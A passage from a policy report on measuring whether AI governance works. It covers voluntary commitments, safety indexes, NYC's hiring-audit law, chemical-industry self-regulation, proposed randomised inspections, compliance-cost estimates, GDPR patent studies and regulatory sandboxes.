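A company can improve its promises without changing its filters, and some evidence, such as SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks, covers only promises. Reported incidents can also rise while harm falls. Suppose companies have ten serious incidents a year and report 20% of them. If a new law cuts the incidents to six and increases reporting to 90%, the official count rises from two to about five.

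### What would show that a rule worked

Suppose a law covers large developers, and their filters stop 90% of dangerous requests the year before it takes effect and 97% the year after. Better technology might have brought some of that improvement anyway. If filters at developers the law doesn't cover improved from 88% to 93% over the same period, the best estimate of the law's effect is two percentage points (7 − 5).

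This method, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups were improving at the same rate beforehand, but they can't prove that the rates would have stayed equal.

Researchers can't easily measure the effect of frontier AI laws by comparing covered companies or states with uncovered ones. The laws cover the largest developers, which differ from the rest in many other ways. A company that rewrites its framework for California will also tend to use it everywhere else, so researchers can't treat its operations in other states as unaffected.

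Only about a dozen companies have published frameworks, too few for a study to detect a modest effect. In a study of 16 AI companies' voluntary commitments, scores had a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. If twelve companies varied that much and a law covered half of them, a gap of less than about 25 points between the two groups' average scores could be due to chance. Scoring the same companies before and after the law would help, because lasting differences between companies wouldn't affect the comparison.

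Reforms also arrive together, so if developers become more careful in 2027, it will be very hard to tell which reform was responsible. The White House wants developers to appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and reports that none would override stronger state laws. Federal rules would therefore add to the state ones.

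Counting disasters won't show whether governance works either, because disasters are too rare. In the earlier insurance example, the dozen developers would have a 30% chance of going ten years without one, or 55% if they halved their risk, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that a law had worked. Studies of catastrophic risk therefore have to measure conduct, but much of the relevant conduct is secret.

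### The White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, paying outsiders who find flaws and publicly reporting what the models can do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

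The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and no company met all three of its indicators.

These scores measure disclosures, so they are weak evidence of conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them.

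High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, but many made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Joining may have helped, but the members are also among the leading developers and may already have had more safety work to publish. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

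The study has no scores from before the commitments and none for companies that never signed, so it can't show that the commitments changed anything. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they have a commercial reason to do that. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them. They also suggest that companies report, perhaps after six months, what they have done and whether the commitment changed their plans. Such reports would be useful, though companies will be inclined to credit the commitment with things they had already planned.

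### What the indexes reward

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the letter grades, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on preparation for extreme risks from future AI, where none scored above a D+.

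The index covers more than the White House study. It includes some evidence of conduct, such as models' results on independent safety tests and companies' responses to serious incidents. But each company's overall grade combines this evidence with its promises and disclosures, so good scores on those can make up for poor conduct.

The index also rewards openness, because the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Companies also get credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. A careful company that disagreed with the institute's politics would lose marks on the endorsement indicator.

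A change in a company's grade may reflect changes in the assessment as well as in the company's practices. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses countries instead of companies. It grades 24 countries' readiness on 22 indicators, using public evidence of laws, institutions and procedures. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

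Under this approach, a government earns credit mostly for having the right arrangements. The detailed checklist includes some actions, such as actual suspensions of AI products, but a country can also earn credit for a law that officials barely enforce. The World Internet Conference says its results shouldn't be read as a ranking. They are most useful as a list of missing institutions, and they can't show whether companies in better-prepared countries behave more safely.

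### Early signs from California and Europe

There are still few systematic studies of compliance with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The closest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Both sets of rules require such frameworks, so the timing suggests that the rules influenced them.

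The substance of the new frameworks improved less, and some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

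Laws that enforce companies' own promises could contribute to this pattern by encouraging companies to make vague ones. Competition could also produce it, and the index doesn't provide enough information to distinguish the two causes.

Whether a company signed the Code is also a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed all of it and came last in the index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. There are too few companies to conclude from this that the Code has no effect, but the results do show that counting signatures is a poor way to measure any effect.

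The index also came too early to show the effects of enforcement. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the European Commission could enforce the duties behind the Code. California's first summary of incident reports, due on 1 January 2027, will add some information about disclosures but little about conduct, unless someone compares the reports with the companies' own records.

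### New York's hiring law

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to select or score job applicants. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

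In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found published audits for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%).

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer that hasn't published an audit may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't count the employers that don't comply, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

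The audits are also weak evidence about bias. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, but employers with worse results have good reason not to publish them. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

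*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits found by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching because the city keeps no central register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

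Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9 (45% divided by 50%). Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 30 of them. If they were all women, the true rate for women is 210 out of 600, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues showed that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

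In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had received only two complaints in two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place.

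A complaint-based system was unlikely to work well here, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the review's 13 recommendations.

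Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem, since computing power and revenue make it clearer which companies they cover. But developers still judge for themselves whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, so a lack of reports is as ambiguous as a missing bias audit. New York's experience shows that a publication duty can fail when regulated companies decide whether it applies and nobody checks, but it isn't evidence that audits would fail under a clearer law with active inspectors.

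### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association later created Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. The association required members to take part, but it had not expelled any company for ignoring the codes by the time Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

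*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared emissions from members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic releases that plants must report to a federal register, adjusted for size and type of business. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

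The programme might have attracted companies that would have improved slowly anyway. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this, using data from 1988 to 2001. They also found that participation increased pollution, by about 16% when weighted by toxicity. But in a separate 2013 study, they found that the programme cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. This may be because another disaster like Bhopal would have hurt the whole industry, while routine emissions attracted less attention.

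AI developers may behave similarly, working hard to prevent incidents that make headlines while neglecting less visible duties such as testing filters in less common languages. The White House accord resembles the early version of Responsible Care because it includes no penalty for companies that break it. The comparison is limited because a dozen closely watched AI companies can't hide violations as easily as hundreds of chemical firms can.

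These studies were possible because the law required companies to report emissions whether or not they joined the programme. There is no equivalent register of AI companies' conduct. Regulators could create one by requiring every large developer to report the same few facts and checking a sample of the reports. These facts could include how often a developer's filters fail a standard test or how many of its internal agents run without monitoring.

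### A feasible better study

The best evidence would come from random assignment, as in the Gujarat audit trial. New York City is an obvious place to start because it has thousands of employers and has promised to improve enforcement. Officials could list 2,000 employers that probably use hiring software, randomly choose half to inspect in the first year, and inspect the other half in the second. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second had published audits by the end of the first year, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

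The inspectors would need the power to demand records, which Wright and colleagues say the law doesn't provide. They should also examine a small sample from the second group at the end of the year. Otherwise, they couldn't tell an employer that had stopped using its tool from one that was hiding it.

With only a dozen frontier developers, a trial of inspections should randomly select duties within each company. Suppose a regulator picks ten duties that inspectors can check, such as keeping tamper-proof logs of AI agents or removing a former employee's access to model weights, which makes 120 cases across the twelve developers. The regulator randomly selects five duties per developer for unannounced inspections over six months, then has a separate team check all 120 cases. If developers meet 51 of the 60 inspected duties and 36 of the 60 uninspected ones, a gap that large would occur by chance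 less than 1% of the time if inspections had no effect.

Comparing duties within the same company also removes the effect of differences between companies in size, wealth and attitude to safety. The main weakness is that inspecting some duties can change how a company performs the others. A company that moves staff from uninspected duties to inspected ones makes inspections look more effective than they are, while one that responds by improving everything makes them look less effective. Keeping the draw secret would reduce the shifting of staff. A round of checks before the inspections begin would provide a baseline for judging whether performance on the uninspected duties later fell or rose.

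Another option is for Illinois to stagger its annual audits when they begin in 2028, drawing lots to decide which developers have their first audit in January and which in July. Researchers could compare the two groups in June. The comparison could detect only a large effect, but it would be easier to arrange than random inspections and would separate the audits' effect from that of other reforms that affected every developer at once.

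All these designs leave some companies unchecked for a time, which is a good reason not to randomise emergency powers or basic protections against theft. But a regulator with too few inspectors has to leave some companies until later anyway, and choosing the order by lot takes little extra work.

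## Evidence on cost, innovation and adoption

A rule that makes developers more careful can still do more harm than good if it costs too much. Researchers find the costs almost as hard to measure as the safety gains, because many costs never appear in a compliance budget.

### Where the costs arise

Staff and testing costs are the easiest to count, since they are mainly wages, auditors' fees and computing time. Delay can cost far more. In the earlier example of a model with a possible $50 billion flaw, each month of waiting cost $200 million in lost benefit.

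A company can also launch a feature in one market and withhold it from another. In 2024 Meta and Apple withheld some AI models and features from the EU and blamed regulation (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*). European users went without them, though a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for such decisions.

Other companies leave a market or never enter it. The newsletter Silicon Continent cites a finding by Janssen and colleagues that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, drove out about a third of available apps. How much users lost depends on which apps those were. Losing a popular app hurts users, but an app that made its money by quietly selling personal data may be what the law was meant to stop.

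Uncertainty about a rule can cost companies money before the rule applies, because they put off investments or prepare for requirements that never come. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early. In it, 75% named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as difficulties, and about half named late standards. Governments can reduce this cost without weakening the rule if they publish guidance before it applies.

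### Small firms and thresholds

A fixed compliance cost, such as the price of a certificate, takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue and may keep the firm out of the market. Revenue thresholds limit this problem. Most duties in California's SB 53 start at $500 million of annual revenue, where a $2 million annual compliance programme would take at most 0.4% of revenue. New York originally defined large developers by computing, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change spares a small company that trains one very large model from the duties of a large developer, even if its model is as dangerous as a big company's.

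Computing thresholds can also exempt risky models. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thresholds for developers don't protect small deployers whose suppliers pass compliance work on to them by contract.

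### What the AI Act might cost

The Commission originally estimated that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, would cost their providers at most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Those figures assumed that harmonised standards would be ready. In 2025 the Commission calculated that costs would be 34% higher without them, an extra €68–204 million a year, and used this increase to support postponing the rules.

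The 34% comes from the same survey of volunteers, which had only 44 responses. On this question, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Using the midpoint of each range, and 80% for the top group, gives an average of 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%, or €113–340 million a year. However, companies that wanted a postponement had a reason to give high figures.

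The largest saving the Commission expected from its amendments was €223 million a year from dropping companies' duty to make sure that staff understand AI. This is between half and three-quarters of the €297–433 million total. The Commission assumed a saving of €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies, but the €1,000 is little more than a guess. If the duty cost €200 per company, the saving would be about €45 million.

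A 2021 dispute shows how much estimates of a law's compliance costs depend on what companies would have done anyway. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left this cost out because most AI companies already had such a system. If 1,000 companies need a €300,000 system and 800 already have one, the law adds €60 million in costs. Counting every system would give €300 million, and counting none would give zero.

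None of these figures estimates the AI Act's cost to developers of frontier models. The Commission's better-known claim of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029 covers its whole package of changes to digital law, so it doesn't measure the Act's cost either.

### Estimates for American laws

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that now has to follow the full law. Two hours of delay would cost about the same amount in the example with the $50 billion flaw.

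Rinehart's article appeared on the website of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation. AEI had already tried the method on a proposed federal reporting rule, for which officials estimated 333 hours of work in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. AEI concluded from this and other comparisons that officials systematically underestimate costs, partly because the chatbots predicted more work in later years. But these comparisons can't show whether the officials or the chatbots are wrong, which could be checked against companies' timesheets.

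The RAISE estimate is also out of date, because the June 2025 draft required regular outside audits and the final law doesn't. But the cost could still rise. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York has given a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules.

Governments have estimated some of their own costs from AI regulation. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed commission for frontier AI companies to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on those companies. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* quotes an official warning that a bill on automated decisions could cost state agencies hundreds of millions a year. Rules for everyday uses of AI can easily cost more in total than rules for a dozen developers because many more organisations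 have to follow them.

Paperwork therefore looks like a weak objection to the current state laws on frontier models. Delay would be a much stronger objection to a law that made companies wait for approval, but these laws don't require approval.

### Two studies of patents

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, found that countries under the GDPR produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than unaffected countries, after accounting for the earlier difference between the two groups. Tomić and Dragičević, in a London School of Economics discussion paper, did not find that the GDPR, the European Green Deal (a package of climate policies) or the AI Act had generally suppressed innovation.

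| | Yoon and colleagues | Tomić and Dragičević |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 559,962 AI patents from the US patent office, 2000–2019 | 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, plus research spending |
| Comparison | EU countries and countries with weaker privacy laws, 48 in all | The EU, the United States and the rest of the world |
| Outcome used for the GDPR | AI patents | Patents in computer security and cryptography |
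| Start of the GDPR's effect | 2011 | 2018 |
| Main weakness | The effect starts seven years before the law applied | The GDPR test doesn't count AI patents, and the AI Act test ends before the Act's adoption |

Yoon and colleagues date the GDPR's effect from 2011, when the EU revived its privacy reform, and argue that inventors react to an announcement without waiting for the law. That is possible, but the formal proposal came only in 2012 and the GDPR didn't apply until 2018. Anything else that held back European AI relative to other countries after 2011 could look like an effect of the GDPR. For example, the machine-learning methods that took off in those years may have helped some countries more than others. Yoon and colleagues did control for research spending, and they report that the effect also appears if they start it in 2016 or 2018, or leave out the countries with the most patents.

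They also convert their coefficients to percentages incorrectly. Their model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of −0.108 means about 10.2% fewer patents, not 10.8%. The error is small here but grows with the size of the effect. For one group of countries they report 103% fewer patents, which is impossible, and the correct figure is about 64%.

Lobbyists have exaggerated the result further. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, which Leroe-Munoz wrote for the business group Bay Area Council, describes the study as covering 27 countries over seven years of the GDPR. The study covers 48 countries, and its data stop a year after the GDPR took effect.

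Tomić and Dragičević's main finding is that European patenting never fell in absolute terms after any of the three packages. This is a weak test in a fast-growing field. If patents would have doubled without a law but grew by only 60% with it, the law suppressed a good deal of innovation even though the total rose.

Their relative figures for the GDPR are less reassuring. From 2015–17 to 2019–22, patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6% in the EU, 47.4% in the United States and 40.4% elsewhere. Patents with applicants or inventors from several countries grew faster in the EU (70.9%) than in the United States (44.2%). The authors treat these as higher-quality patents, but international teamwork is only a rough sign of quality.

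They also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries that resembled the EU before 2018. The EU's later share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points below the mix's, but the p-value was 0.25, too high to rule out chance. The test ranked the EU against only eleven other countries, so the p-value could not fall below one in twelve, or about 0.08, and even a very large effect would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

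Their test of the AI Act compares 2016–20 with 2021 alone. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024, so the test can show at most how inventors reacted to a proposal. The EU was also subsidising chips and digital research at the time. The paper acknowledges that the test can't separate the effects of the subsidies from those of the regulation.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They count different patents at different offices, place the start of the GDPR's effect seven years apart, and use different standards for "suppression". In both, the EU fell behind the comparison countries after the GDPR on the simplest count of patents.

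A law can change the kind of innovation as well as the amount. A third study, *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patents from 57 countries by how much data the methods need. According to VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), companies more exposed to EU markets filed more patents on data-saving methods after the GDPR and fewer on data-intensive ones. Total AI patenting in the EU still appears to have fallen, and established firms became more dominant.

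### Can privacy law stand in for frontier rules?

The 10.8% figure does not predict the effect of SB 53, because the GDPR is a much broader law. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, and it restricts data that many AI methods need. SB 53's main duties apply to a small number of very large developers and do not restrict most of their training data. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier progress, since developers keep many of their best methods secret.

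The evidence on the GDPR is more useful for predicting who will bear the burden of regulation. The number of investments in EU start-ups fell by about a third after the law took effect, while deals elsewhere rose slightly, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which drug companies formed fewer new partnerships and relied more on existing ones, which shut out young firms. Clinical trials under the GDPR also took longer and were less likely to finish.

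A law with a high revenue threshold, such as SB 53, avoids much of this harm to small firms. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to small companies too, though with some concessions, so the GDPR is a better guide to the effects of those rules than to the effects of SB 53. It is little help in predicting the effects of licensing, where the main burden would be waiting for a decision.

### Does trust speed up adoption?

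Supporters of regulation often argue that it offsets part of its cost by making people more willing to use AI. The Commission assumed this in its original assessment of the AI Act, as did the British committee that warned AI wouldn't spread without trust. The assumption is reasonable, but surveys of trust can't confirm it. Someone may say in a survey that they distrust chatbots and still use one every day because it saves time or their employer expects it. People may also trust a product because they already use it.

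The UCLA Anderson Review found no sign that the GDPR's costs had made consumers want to weaken it, but people can support a law without using more of the products it covers.

Figures on AI use don't isolate the effect of trust on adoption. In European data cited by the Commission, 13.5% of companies with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 41% of large companies. Both groups operate under the same laws, so much of the gap probably reflects differences in money, skills and data. Unclear rules may also slow adoption. When the Commission consulted organisations that use AI, their most common complaint about the AI Act was the lack of standards, guidance and other tools, followed by uncertainty about which rules applied.

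The closest evidence in favour is the earlier study of ISO 9001, in which certified companies' sales grew faster, though good management may explain part of that. A more direct test would be to offer 200 hospitals the same AI tool and give a randomly chosen half an independent audit report on it. If 35 of the 100 hospitals with the report were using the tool a year later, compared with 20 of the 100 without it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

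Faster adoption isn't always a success. If an audit found that a diagnostic tool missed tumours, a useful report would make hospitals less likely to buy it. Regulators should want people to trust safe products more than unsafe ones, and a survey about trust in AI as a whole can't measure whether they do.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product on a limited number of customers, sometimes under adjusted rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first one in 2015, for financial technology, and more than 50 countries have copied it. The FCA chooses companies that need its help and whose products are genuinely new and would benefit consumers. Each company gets a case officer who helps it design the test and obtain authorisation. After about six months of testing, the company submits a report and leaves the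 sandbox.

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five groups of companies to enter a regulatory sandbox, between 2016 and 2019. It compared companies that had entered with those that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, companies raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. The gains were larger for small and young companies, which investors know least about. This fits the idea that supervision reassures investors.

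The sandbox's effect is hard to measure because the FCA chose which companies to admit. It admitted 118 of 375 applicants and doesn't name the ones it rejected, so researchers can't compare companies that just got in with those that just missed out. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because the FCA considered both groups good enough to admit. But if later entrants put off raising money until they were in, the early ones would look more successful than they were. Cornelli and colleagues also matched sandbox companies with similar outsiders and again found a gain of about 15%. The sandbox companies were more likely to still be operating (75%, compared with 60% of the outsiders), but the FCA may have chosen companies that were already more likely to survive.

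*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reached a different conclusion about the same sandbox. Participants did better than similar companies outside, but not significantly better after entering than before, which suggests that selection explains much of their success. However, the fundraising comparison included only 38 sandbox companies, so it could easily have missed a 15% gain.

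Hellmann and colleagues also found that when a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. Competitors may have copied solutions that the FCA had accepted. If so, a sandbox can be useful even when it does little for the companies inside. Alternatively, the FCA may have admitted companies from industries that were about to grow anyway.

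The Commission planned three full-time staff for the EU's own AI sandbox, too few to give many companies the individual help that the FCA offers. If more suitable companies apply than the sandbox can take, the Commission could choose among them at random, which would finally let researchers make a fair comparison between companies that were admitted and those that were not.

A sandbox suits products that do little harm when few people use them, such as a payment app or a hospital's booking assistant. It protects much less against a frontier model that can attack other systems before it has any customers, as in the Hugging Face break-in.
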